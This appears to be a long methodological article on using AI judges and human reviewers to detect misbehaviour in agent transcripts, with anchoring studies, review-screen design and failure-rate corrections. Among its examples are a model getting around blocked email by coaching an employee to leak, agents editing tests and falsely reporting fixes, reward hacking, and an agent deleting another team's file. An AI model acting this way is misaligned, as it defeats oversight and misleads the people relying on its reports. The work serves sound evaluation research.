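These results support keeping the judge's option to decline, with controls on its use. The judge should have to name what is missing, such as an instruction or a tool result, and software can often check whether it is absent. The test set should include clear cases, to measure how often the judge declines when it should answer, and cases with a vital piece of information removed, where declining is correct.

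The tool can look for missing information before withholding a verdict. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a method for checking factual answers in which the judge first relies on memory. If its confidence is too low, the software searches the web and the judge tries again with the results, abstaining only if its confidence is still too low. The method uses human labels or reference answers to set both confidence thresholds so that the error rate among accepted verdicts stays below a chosen limit. With a 20% limit, one judge settled about 45% of questions in a trivia benchmark without searching. For an agent transcript, the equivalent of a search might be fetching the final state of the database or rerunning the original tests.

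Reviewers need enough time to read every case the tool leaves undecided. If the queue is too long, the team can raise the penalty for a review in Chow's rule until the number of cases fits the available hours. Raising the penalty from 2 to 4 shrinks the band for review from 2–60% to 4–20%. The tool then issues more verdicts and makes more mistakes, but reviewers can read all the remaining cases. If the band is still too wide, the team needs a better judge or more reviewers.

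### Two practices at Anthropic

Anthropic has published two quite different ways of withholding verdicts. Its guide to agent evaluations recommends that a judge model answer "Unknown" when it lacks information. The judge decides case by case whether to withhold a verdict, and the rest of the evaluation runs automatically. Once the system is robust, occasional human review is enough, according to the guide. This approach suits a product team that runs the same tests after every change and has already compared its judge with experts.

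In a report on Anthropic's alignment blog, Lynch and colleagues looked for new kinds of misbehaviour. They used Petri, a tool in which one model simulates another's users and environment, to explore many invented workplaces. They read the transcripts themselves and chose the clearest examples as case studies. They ran each main scenario 20 times per model only after this, and had a GPT-5.5 judge count how often the behaviour recurred.

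The researchers gave no count for one behaviour. In that scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 worked as an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic and believed that the company had published a misleading safety result. Managers told Claude to drop the matter, and the software blocked Claude's email to outside auditors. Claude then passed evidence to a frightened junior employee, kept reminding her what was at stake and drafted the question that she posted to researchers at other companies. Each message seemed reasonable on its own, and the researchers concluded that they had no reliable automated judge for the overall pattern.

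They did count the narrower case in which the model itself sent confidential information outside the company without permission. Opus 4.5 did so in none of its 20 runs, partly because the researchers had changed the scenario since finding the original case. But the measure would have missed the original behaviour anyway, because a person made the final post. A tool that reported only this verdict could pass a run in which a model coached someone else to disclose the information.

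Cases chosen by hand can't show how common a behaviour is. The researchers searched for striking failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models, so they warn against using their rates to rank models. The error bars on those rates also cover only chance variation between runs, not the judge's mistakes.

The two practices suit different stages of the work. An "Unknown" option is useful when a team knows what it is looking for but the judge might lack a fact it needs. The option offers little protection when nobody has yet defined the behaviour, because a judge that doesn't recognise a pattern is unlikely to answer "Unknown". People have to read transcripts at that stage. If they can then describe the behaviour clearly enough for others to label it consistently, the team can build a judge and test it on those labels.

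## Showing reviewers evidence without steering them

When a tool sends a case to a person, the way it displays the case can still bias the review. Suppose a reviewer opens the date example and sees a green "pass" above the judge's explanation that the agent repaired the function and all twelve tests succeed. The reviewer will probably check whether the explanation is plausible, which it is, instead of working out what the agent did.

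Reviewers who see a verdict may anchor on it, adjusting too little from the label as they read. After a "pass", they may search less carefully. After a "fail" that cites an edit at step 14, they may confirm the edit and stop before reaching the agent's misleading report. The review form can also steer them. If it has boxes only for edited tests and network access, they may overlook a leaked password.

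No published experiment seems to have given safety evaluators the same agent transcripts with and without a verdict. The closest evidence comes from radiology, data labelling and a few studies of people checking the work of chatbots and agents.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed a new AI product had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had simulated it. They made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports how many mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

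| Readers | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops are striking, but they combine the harm from wrong suggestions with the benefit of correct ones. The two effects can't be separated because, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, the study had no comparison with radiologists reading unaided. For example, if inexperienced readers would have rated 60% of the images correctly on their own, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40.

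Another mammography experiment tested something close to a wrong "pass". According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated no cancer. The readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, so the suggestion affected their search as well as their decision.

If transcript reviewers reacted the same way, a human check would lose much of its value. Suppose a judge misses 20 of 100 failures and a person then reads those 20 runs. The person would find about 14 of them at a sensitivity of 71%, but only about eight at 39%.

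False alarms can sway readers too, although experience may protect them. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. These groups are small, and the very experienced radiologists in the mammography study were also swayed. Few safety reviewers have comparable experience, since they may be reading the first few hundred transcripts anyone has seen from a new model.

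Computer-aided detection (CAD), an older technology, marks suspicious spots on a mammogram without giving a verdict, so it resembles a flag. Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied what happened when clinics adopted it. According to NEJM Clinician, the study covered 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 sites, seven of which introduced CAD during the study. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, or about 30 more false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer. Contemporary OB/GYN reports that biopsies rose by 19.7% while the cancer detection rate stayed the same. Sensitivity rose, but Health Imaging's *Study questions value of CAD for mammography* notes that the increase was not statistically significant.

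The marks did help radiologists find cancers in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*. The study used 120 cases, including 31 cancers that earlier readers had missed or that had not yet been visible. With CAD, 19 radiologists identified the cancer in 42.1% of their readings of cancer cases, up from 32.2%, but they also recalled 23.9% of healthy women, up from 16.9%. That was about two extra false alarms for each extra cancer found, in a set where a quarter of the cases were cancers. If flags changed transcript reviewers' error rates by the same amounts and only 1% of runs were bad, there would be about 70 extra false alarms for each extra failure found.

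CAD made almost three marks per case in that study, and a steady supply of marks seems to change what readers count as suspicious.

Reviewers may also miss failures because failures are often rare. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In the earlier example of 100,000 runs, even someone who read only the flagged transcripts would see about 50 harmless ones for every bad one.

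All these effects probably run in the same direction for transcripts, but there is no good reason to expect them to be the same size. A reviewer can check a judge model's claim against a tool result, which is easier than settling a disagreement about a shadow on an X-ray. But a judge model usually gives a fluent explanation with its label, which may be more persuasive than a number on a scale.

### Annotators who see a model's label

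*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested whether correcting a model's labels is faster than starting from nothing, using 410 online workers. The main task was to label 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccines in New York with any of 20 themes. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. One group saw only the excerpts. Other groups also saw GPT-4's suggestions, either as text or already highlighted on the form.

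Without suggestions, a majority of annotators chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen, compared with 81% to 87% with suggestions. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to 38% when the form highlighted those labels in advance. The suggestions saved no time. Annotators took 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although the assisted groups also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. The assisted groups did feel more confident in their work.

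The experiment shows why people shouldn't see a judge's labels while they produce the labels used to test that judge. GPT-4's labels had an average F1 score of 0.47 when measured against the unassisted majority, but 0.79 when measured against people who had seen its suggestions. A safety team that showed reviewers its judge's labels could likewise report a large improvement in the judge without having changed it. Agreement between reviewers would rise too, for the same reason. The experiment can't show that people's labels got worse, because the task has no correct answers to look up.

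Automated suggestions can also change how often reviewers report a behaviour. The majority of unassisted reviewers marked 4 excerpts as showing people basing vaccine decisions on data, while the group that saw GPT-4's suggestions as text marked 19. A similar shift in a safety evaluation could make a rare behaviour look common.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check suggested emissions figures against tables from company reports, a task with correct answers. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, and four of the seven that counted towards the results were wrong. Half of the participants only had to mark the figures they thought were wrong, while the other half also had to enter the correct ones.

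The people with this extra work made fewer corrections and let more errors through. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher in the raw comparison (68% against 66%) and no different in the regression. Similar overall accuracy is not very reassuring for a safety tool, because an accepted error may be a missed failure.

Many review forms let reviewers agree with the judge in one click but require an explanation if they disagree. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sensibly recommends requiring a written reason in both cases and auditing a sample of the agreements for rubber-stamping.

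Participants in Beck and colleagues' study caught 82% of simple slips, such as two confused digits, but 31% of errors they could recognise only by understanding the reporting rules. Transcript reviewers often face the second kind of error. For example, the command that uploads a software package looks the same whether or not the exercise permits it.

A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants had no clear effect, though it was only 75 pence. Participants who were first shown three wrong suggestions were no better at catching later errors than those who were first shown three correct ones, so a short practice round in which the judge makes visible mistakes may not be enough to make reviewers more vigilant. Participants who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors, so it may help to include a few sceptics among the reviewers.

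### People checking chatbots and agents

Google DeepMind ran the closest thing to a test of a review screen for evaluators. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built a model that checks sentences written by Gemini. It searches the web, selects quotations, explains its reasoning and labels each sentence accurate or inaccurate. On 1,918 sentences, the model was right 87.7% of the time, while individual people were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better.

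The researchers gave those difficult sentences to separate groups of raters and showed each group a different part of the model's output. Only search results and selected quotations, shown without reasoning or a label, significantly raised average accuracy, to 73.3%. When the model's hidden label was right, this evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the label was wrong, raters with the evidence were 64.0% accurate, compared with 61.5% for raters without help, so the evidence did no measurable harm.

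Raters who also saw the model's reasoning and labels did better when the model was right, with 84% to 86% accuracy. But they did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong, and their overall accuracy was not significantly better. A label with a confidence score also misled raters. A label alone lowered accuracy on the model's mistakes too, but the drop was not statistically significant.

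Showing confidence scores, a popular remedy for automation bias, may not prevent it. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch has suggested that showing the probability of each output could reduce the bias. In DeepMind's experiment, however, raters still relied too much on the labels, even though the scores beside them were fairly accurate and all 62% or below.

When a tool sends only uncertain cases to people, reviewers see the cases on which an automated judge's answer is least useful, so these are poor cases on which to display it. Suppose seeing the answer raises reviewers' accuracy by 14 percentage points when the answer is right and lowers it by 20 when it is wrong. If the judge is right 95% of the time, showing its answer raises accuracy by about 12 points on average. If the judge is right 60% of the time, as it might be on uncertain cases, the average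 gain is less than half a point.

When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of raters, practice had raised unassisted accuracy across all sentences from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer gave a significant benefit on the difficult sentences, and the full output with labels and confidence made raters worse. A team should therefore repeat any comparison of screens after its reviewers have gained experience.

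A screen that shows no verdict can also mislead reviewers. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which technology workers, 12 per study, checked a web agent's work. In the second study, participants saw three kinds of summary. They recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's actions, 52% with a written answer that linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because participants did different tasks with each kind of summary.

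Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A summary of the date example could have the same effect, because rewriting a function, running the tests, making another change and running them again is what a competent programmer would do. A tool that withholds its verdict but opens with a tidy summary of the steps may still make the reviewer think the run was fine.

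For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist directly to the transcript. Participants who found an error took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 with the standard display. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 77% compared with 73%. However, when participants missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the standard one. The checklist put a green tick, in effect a small verdict, beside any requirement the agent claimed to have met, even when the claim was false. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence.

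### Judging first and weighing both sides

The most direct remedy is to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the judge's. Researchers call this kind of intervention cognitive forcing because it makes people think before they can accept advice. Jain and colleagues cite Buçinca and colleagues (2021) for evidence that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance.

Recording an answer first doesn't stop people from changing their minds for bad reasons. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. Everyone recorded an answer and how likely they thought it was, then consulted a chatbot that they knew was usually right. The average probability they gave the chatbot's answer rose from 53% to 81%. They moved towards its answer even when it was wrong, though by less.

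Deferring made sense for these participants. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 55% to 71%, and always accepting it would have raised it to 75%. A safety reviewer may likewise be right to change an answer when the judge flags a passage they missed. The tool should keep both the original answer and the revised one, because only the original is independent of the judge.

The tool should also record why the reviewer changed their mind. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes radiology residents who reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When they changed a rating, sometimes the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason. A transcript reviewer who changes an answer could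 cite the step that persuaded them. If they can't name one, the change probably reflects trust in the automated judge.

Having reviewers judge each run before seeing the automated verdict adds little time if they would have read the whole transcript anyway. If the reviewer and the judge disagree on 10% of 300 runs and each second look takes five minutes, the comparison adds two and a half hours to about 100 hours of reading. The main drawback is that reviewers can't save time by skimming runs that the judge has passed. Schroeder and colleagues' annotators also generally rated the suggestions as helpful and felt more confident with them, so reviewers may complain if a team hides them.

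Another approach is to give evidence for and against each possible conclusion without recommending one, which Miller (2023) calls "evaluative AI". Recchia and colleagues tested something similar by showing half of their participants the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation began. This brought no significant improvement overall. In an exploratory analysis, those participants were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, which matters most for catching errors, but their probabilities were less accurate (Brier score 0.376 versus 0.329, where lower is better).

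Jain and colleagues tested a similar condition, in which the model made one full argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not. This neither helped raters when the model was right nor hurt them when it was wrong, and the researchers suggest that raters may have ignored the arguments. Presenting both sides is therefore a plausible approach with little evidence behind it. It is also risky in transcript review, because a language model can write a respectable defence of almost any cheat, and that defence would get equal space on the screen. Linking every argument to a step in the record would at least let the reviewer check it.

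Hiding the first verdict is worthwhile even when the second reviewer is an AI. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) finds that a false claim from an earlier screening can change a judge's verdict even when the judge can inspect the evidence itself. A tool that asks one judge to check another should therefore withhold the first judge's label, since the second judge may otherwise repeat it.

### Two tools for reading transcripts

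In October 2026, UK AISI and Meridian Labs released a tool that leaves the conclusion about a run to the reviewer. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool turns a long run into a timeline. One part of the software copies facts from the log, such as how many tokens each turn used and when the agent started a sub-agent (a helper that does part of the work). Judge models then label each stretch of activity, using categories the evaluator defined in advance. A reviewer can click a label to go to the turns behind it.

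In the worked example, Claude Opus 4.7 had to produce a machine-learning paper. It generated about 13 million tokens and started 79 sub-agents. A judge classified each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times by research activity, and the timeline shows the most common answer. A grey strip underneath gets darker where the five answers disagree. They were unanimous for 474 outputs (82%), and the strip shows reviewers which of the others need more caution. Pilditch and colleagues acknowledge that unanimous labels can still be wrong.

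The timeline showed that the judge labelled only two of the 580 outputs as forming a hypothesis, which a reader of the raw log might not have noticed. Pilditch and colleagues don't conclude from this that the agent had few ideas, because each output could receive only one main label and the judge may have missed hypotheses that appeared alongside other work. A tool that reported "insufficient hypothesis formation: fail" would have hidden the possibility that the judge undercounted.

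Transect also adds a "none of the above" category to its built-in classifications if the evaluator has left it out. Without this option, several judges might agree on the same wrong label for a harm that no category covers. A judge can still force an unfamiliar behaviour into a familiar category, though.

Some of Transect's defaults need care in safety work. When a task has several attempts and the evaluator hasn't chosen any, Transect analyses only the earliest successful one. If the agent leaked a password in a failed attempt, the reviewer would not see the leak. An evaluator looking for harm should select every attempt or a random sample.

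The built-in classifier for phases of activity also works from shortened extracts. It receives up to 300 characters of a message and the names of the tools the agent used. In the date example, its input might show that the agent called a file-editing tool at step 14 but not that the file contained the tests. A custom scanner can read the full tool call, as the one in the worked example did. The software can also write a headline and short summary for each phase, but agreement on the labels does not show that the summaries are accurate. A team worried about anchoring can switch them off.

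Pilditch and colleagues demonstrate Transect on one run, which doesn't test whether it helps reviewers catch more failures. That test is worth running because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' linked display helped people find errors faster without making them much more accurate.

Anthropic's evaluation plugin for Claude Code, its coding agent, shows how a workflow can steer people before they have read anything. *Claude's new auto eval tool* (Husain, 2026) describes trying the plugin on conversations from an apartment-leasing assistant. The plugin suggested several possible failures and immediately asked which one to turn into an automated check, recommending one about the rules for transferring calls. Husain and his colleague Isaac Flath had not yet reviewed the conversations, so they couldn't tell whether call transfers were a real problem, or whether other problems mattered more. They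 accepted the recommendation because they expected a typical user to do so.

The plugin then prompted them to skim long conversations in a text file and report any wrong labels in a separate chat. Later it showed them the totals for each label and prompted them to say whether they would have scored any case differently. Nobody can tell from totals, because a judge's count of 80 passes and 20 failures would be the same if it had swapped the labels on ten of each. Husain eventually had Claude build a web page where the two of them could read the conversations and correct the labels in one place.

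Husain's third complaint was that a single pass-or-fail verdict combined four checks. The assistant had to ask for confirmation exactly once, transfer the call immediately after the caller agreed, stay silent during the transfer, and avoid mentioning its tools aloud. A reviewer who sees "fail" doesn't know which rule to look at. Errors also accumulate, so if each check wrongly fails 5% of good calls, independently of the others, the combined verdict wrongly fails about 19%. Only the confirmation check needed a judge model, and the other three could have been ordinary code.

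Husain thought the plugin was better at finding problems than any similar tool he had seen. This is a good use of AI suggestions, because a list of possible problems can prompt people to look at conversations they would otherwise have skipped. The trouble was that the plugin asked users to make decisions before they had seen the data. Its developer told Husain he would update it, so these faults may be fixed.

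### A review screen

The design below is for runs short enough to read in full. It draws on the experiments above, but nobody has tested the full design on safety reviewers.

| Stage | What the reviewer sees | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Read | The task and its rules, the full transcript, and a list of file changes, network connections and errors that code has extracted | The score, the judge's flags and labels, the model's name and other reviewers' answers |
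| Answer | An open question, then one question for each label | The same |
| Compare | The reviewer's saved answers beside the judge's flags, labels and reasons | Other reviewers' answers, until everyone has finished |

The task and its rules should come first because the reviewer needs them to recognise a forbidden edit. The extracted list should use the same format for every run and neutral wording, such as "Step 14: wrote to tests/test_dates.py" rather than "suspicious edit". It should have no green ticks, and the reviewer should be able to click any entry to see the full tool call and its result.

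Reviewers answer the open question before the label questions so that the labels don't determine what they look for. The open question could be "What did the agent do that the person who set the task would want to know about?" In the date example, a reviewer might write that the agent changed an expected answer and then reported that it had fixed the bug. The team can also use the free-text answers to find missing label questions. If six reviewers independently describe leaked passwords, the team should add a question about them.

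Each label then gets its own question, so the date example needs one about the forbidden edit and another about whether the agent disclosed it. Reviewers answer "yes", "no" or "cannot tell", and each answer requires the same amount of work. To answer "yes", they cite a step; to answer "no", they name the part of the record they checked; and to answer "cannot tell", they name what is missing. If the team needs an overall pass or fail, it can calculate one from these answers using a published rule.

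Once the reviewer has saved their answers, the screen shows the judge's flags and then its labels. Showing the flags first lets the reviewer examine any passage they missed before seeing the judge's labels. They can then change an answer by citing the step that persuaded them, and the tool keeps the original. The team should use the original answers to measure how well the judge agrees with people, and the revised ones to decide what happened in the run.

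A reviewer can't read all of a run that is several million tokens long, so the tool has to choose passages, and that choice steers the reviewer however the passages are displayed. The tool can reduce this effect by mixing in random passages and leaving off the labels. If it shows eight flagged passages and four random ones in the order they occurred, the reviewer can't assume that all of them are suspicious. The software should copy each passage directly from the log, along with several steps before and after it, instead of having a model paraphrase it.

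The team can check whether reviewers are paying attention by planting runs with known failures among the real ones. Reviewers should know that planted runs exist but not which ones they are. Real failures from earlier evaluations work best. If the team has to create a failure by altering a clean run, someone should check that the failure is there and that the rest of the transcript is consistent with it.

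Different planted runs can test for different problems:

- A failure late in a long run shows whether reviewers stop early.
- Two unrelated failures in one run show whether they stop after finding the first.
- A failure that none of the label questions covers shows whether they use the free-text field.
- A failure that the judge really did pass shows whether reviewers who found it abandon a correct answer when they see the judge's label.

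Twenty planted runs add almost seven hours of reading per reviewer at 20 minutes each, and they give only a rough estimate of the reviewer's sensitivity. A reviewer who finds 16 of 20 could have a true sensitivity from about 56% to 94%. If five reviewers of similar ability together find 80 of 100, the range for the group narrows to about 71% to 87%. The team can use the group estimate to calculate how many clean transcripts it needs to rule out a given failure rate.

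The team must exclude planted runs from the reported failure rate. Planted runs may make reviewers expect more failures than there are, so the team should watch for a rise in false alarms on ordinary runs. A reviewer who misses a planted failure should see the relevant steps soon after submitting their answers, while they still remember the run.

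## Reporting results when verdicts are withheld

When a tool withholds some verdicts, a team can't report a single failure rate without assuming something about those cases. Suppose the team tests an agent 1,000 times. The tool gives a verdict on 900 runs, including 18 failures, and withholds one on the other 100. If none of the 100 is a failure, the overall rate is 1.8%. If all of them are, it is 118 out of 1,000, or 11.8%. Until someone reads the 100 runs, the team knows only that the rate is between 1.8% and 11.8%, assuming the tool's other 900 verdicts are correct.

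Leaving out withheld runs gives a fair failure rate only if they fail as often as the rest. They may not, because the tool usually withholds a verdict when a run is hard to judge. Suppose a tool finds 18 failures in 900 runs and withholds verdicts on another 100. The failure rate without the withheld runs is 2.0%. If reviewers read all 100 and find 30 failures, the rate becomes 48 out of 1,000, or 4.8%, more than twice as high.

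Dropping cases also lets the tool's settings change the result. If the team raised the confidence threshold and the tool withheld verdicts on another 100 runs, ten of them failures, the remaining 800 verdicts would include eight failures. The published rate would halve to 1.0% without any change in the agent. Comparisons between models are distorted in the same way when the tool withholds more verdicts for one model than for another.

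A team that can't read all 100 runs can read a random sample. If it reads 40 and finds 12 failures, the 100 probably contain between 20 and 43 failures, which puts the overall failure rate between 3.8% and 6.1%. This calculation wouldn't work if reviewers chose the 40 shortest runs instead.

Readers can work out the bounds only if the team publishes the number of withheld cases. *BenchShield* (2026), a system for detecting reward hacking in agent benchmarks, records the task outcome separately from an integrity verdict with four possible values. "Checked" means the evidence satisfied the checks, "AgentViolation" that the agent tried or used a forbidden route, and "VectorExposed" that such a route existed but there is no evidence the agent took it. "Inconclusive" covers missing or contradictory evidence and events the software doesn't recognise. Because "Inconclusive" describes a limit of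 the evidence rather than the agent's behaviour, counting those runs as "Checked" would make the lower bound on the violation rate the main reported result.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

The judge's mistakes on the remaining cases also distort the rate. The standard correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978. It is the formula for estimating a base rate from a judge's flags, rewritten in terms of specificity:

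true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the two sources of a judge's flags, which are bad cases it catches and acceptable cases it flags by mistake:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives the correction.

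The SARSteer judge, for example, had a sensitivity of 0.984 and a specificity of 0.863. If its verdicts gave an attack success rate of 20% on new material, the corrected rate would be 0.063 / 0.847, or about 7.4%. Nearly two-thirds of the apparent successes would be false alarms.

The size of the correction depends on the reported rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a GPT-5.4 judge to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. The judge's sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%. With those error rates, a reported 5% becomes about 2.1%, but a reported 20% stays at 20% because misses and false alarms cancel out. The paper prints the raw and corrected rates side by side, which is good practice because readers can see how much the correction changes each result.

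### When the correction fails

The formula needs accurate error rates, and these can change from one set of outputs to the next. All of the SARSteer judge's false alarms were refusals followed by harmless advice. A model that refuses in one curt sentence would give the judge fewer chances to make that mistake. If the false-alarm rate on its replies were 5% instead of 13.7%, a reported 20% would correspond to a true rate of about 16%. If the new model offered more advice than the old ones and the false-alarm rate rose to 20%, that same reported 20% would correspond to a true rate of zero.

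*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that using one set of judge error rates for several models requires a "judge-invariance assumption". This assumption often fails for red-teaming judges, so a team should label some of a new model's outputs before correcting that model's rate.

Even when the error rates do carry over, small samples make the corrected rate imprecise. Lin and colleagues estimated specificity from 314 safe responses, so the true value could be anywhere from about 82% to 90%. The corrected rate in the example then ranges from about 3% to 11%, before allowing for chance variation in the reported 20%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* comes with free code that calculates the corrected rate and its confidence interval.

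With very few labels, correction can produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checks whether products and films that language models recommend exist in a given catalogue. For the film catalogue, the specificity estimate rested on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The paper sensibly kept the raw rates as its main result.

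The correction formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, so weak judges magnify every error. The four judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* averaged 57% accuracy on balanced data, which makes the divisor 0.14, so an error of one percentage point in the reported rate becomes an error of about seven points in the corrected rate.

The formula can't correct for missed defects when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes this happening with agents that handle customers' transactions. The judge flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and the corrected rate was zero or less. The paper also warns against mixing units. Its sensitivity of about 0.2 was for patterns of defects, while the reported rate was for single turns of conversation, so the paper gives its corrected figures for other batches only as rough orders of magnitude.

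The judge is probably more accurate on the 900 runs it kept than on the full 1,000, so applying error rates from the full set would overcorrect the results. The team can avoid the formula here by reading all 18 reported failures and a random 300 of the 882 passes. If four of the 18 are false alarms and all 300 passes are clean, the unread passes probably contain no more than about seven failures. Adding the 14 confirmed failures and the 30 from the withheld runs gives a total of 44 to 51, or 4.4% to 5.1% of all runs, if the reviewers are right.

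### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines a small number of human labels with a large number of judge labels. Suppose a team has 10,000 runs and people label a random 300. They find 15 failures, or 5%. The judge flagged 9% of the same 300 runs but only 7% of all 10,000, so the sample happened to contain more suspicious runs than the full set, and probably more failures too. The method lowers the human figure to allow for this. In the version called PPI++, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* compares with Rogan–Gladen,

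estimated rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in the sample).

The software sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. With λ at 0.6, the estimate is 5% + 0.6 × (7% − 9%), or 3.8%. If the judge's labels were only weakly correlated with the human ones, λ would be close to zero and the estimate would stay close to 5%.

This method's human labels come from the runs being measured, so unlike Rogan–Gladen, it doesn't require assuming that the judge's error rates carried over from other data. A bad judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. With the silent judge, both of the judge's rates would be zero, and the method would return the human rate. But each new set of runs needs its own random sample of human labels.

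An automated judge can save a lot of human labelling when failures are common. Suppose a judge catches 95% of failures and wrongly flags 3% of clean runs, and many runs have no human label. If 5% of runs are failures, 300 human labels plus the judge's labels are as informative as about 700 human labels alone. If only 0.8% are failures, they are as informative as about 370, because most of the judge's flags are false alarms.

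*The RAT* (2026) found a similar limit with a different statistical method, in tests of systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Adding 5,000 judge labels to 200 human ones narrowed a confidence interval only from 0.094 to 0.080, the same reduction that about 75 more human labels would have given.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) cites eight papers since 2024 that use prediction-powered inference to evaluate AI. Most of this work assumes that the choice of cases to label doesn't depend on earlier results. Reviewers violate that assumption when they find one case of cheating and then look for similar runs, so the team should leave those extra labels out of the estimate unless it uses one of the newer methods that allow for them.

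### Cheating rates close to zero

False alarms matter most when a published rate is small. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. It gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a cheating rate of 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios, with five repeats of every variant.

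Gray Swan defines the rate on the tracker's front page as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, but does not say there whether code, a judge model or a person decides that. Code could check some cases. In one run that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. A program can check whether the file is gone. But cheating on this benchmark also includes reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, which usually takes judgement to recognise.

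The method matters a great deal at these rates. Suppose a judge model catches 95% of cheating runs and wrongly flags 3% of clean ones, which would be good by the standards of METR's tests. A true rate of 0.8% would then appear as

0.95 × 0.8% + 0.03 × 99.2% = 3.7%.

A true rate of 4.1% would appear as 6.8%, so a fivefold difference between two models would look less than twofold.

If Gray Swan's judge had wrongly flagged about 3% of Astra's honest runs, the published cheating rate would have been about 3% even if Astra had never cheated. The published rate was 0.8%, which is decent evidence that the judge raised few false alarms on Astra. But we can't tell from it how many cheats the judge missed. If the judge caught only one cheat in five, a true rate of 4% would be reported as 0.8%. The judge could also raise more false alarms on Claude, whose honest runs might look more suspicious.

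Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. Such intervals normally cover chance variation between runs and scenarios, so labelling errors would add further uncertainty.

A narrow definition of cheating can also keep the reported rate low. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants a known exploit in command-line tasks and uses code to check whether the agent used it. An agent that cheats only outside the planted folder counts as not hacking. This should produce very few false alarms, but a report should describe the result as the rate at which agents used the planted exploit.

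Audits of hacking tasks have produced cheating rates that differ a hundredfold. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) cites earlier findings of cheating in 0.3% of logs and in 3.4% of successful runs on the benchmark Cybench. Kouremetis's own study audited 1,518 transcripts from 22 models individually and found cheating in 37.1% of passes when the prompt did not forbid it. These figures have different denominators. The cheated passes make up about 15% of all runs, which is the fairer comparison with 0.3%. The studies also tested different models, so closer reading of transcripts explains only part of the gap, and probably no one can measure that part now.

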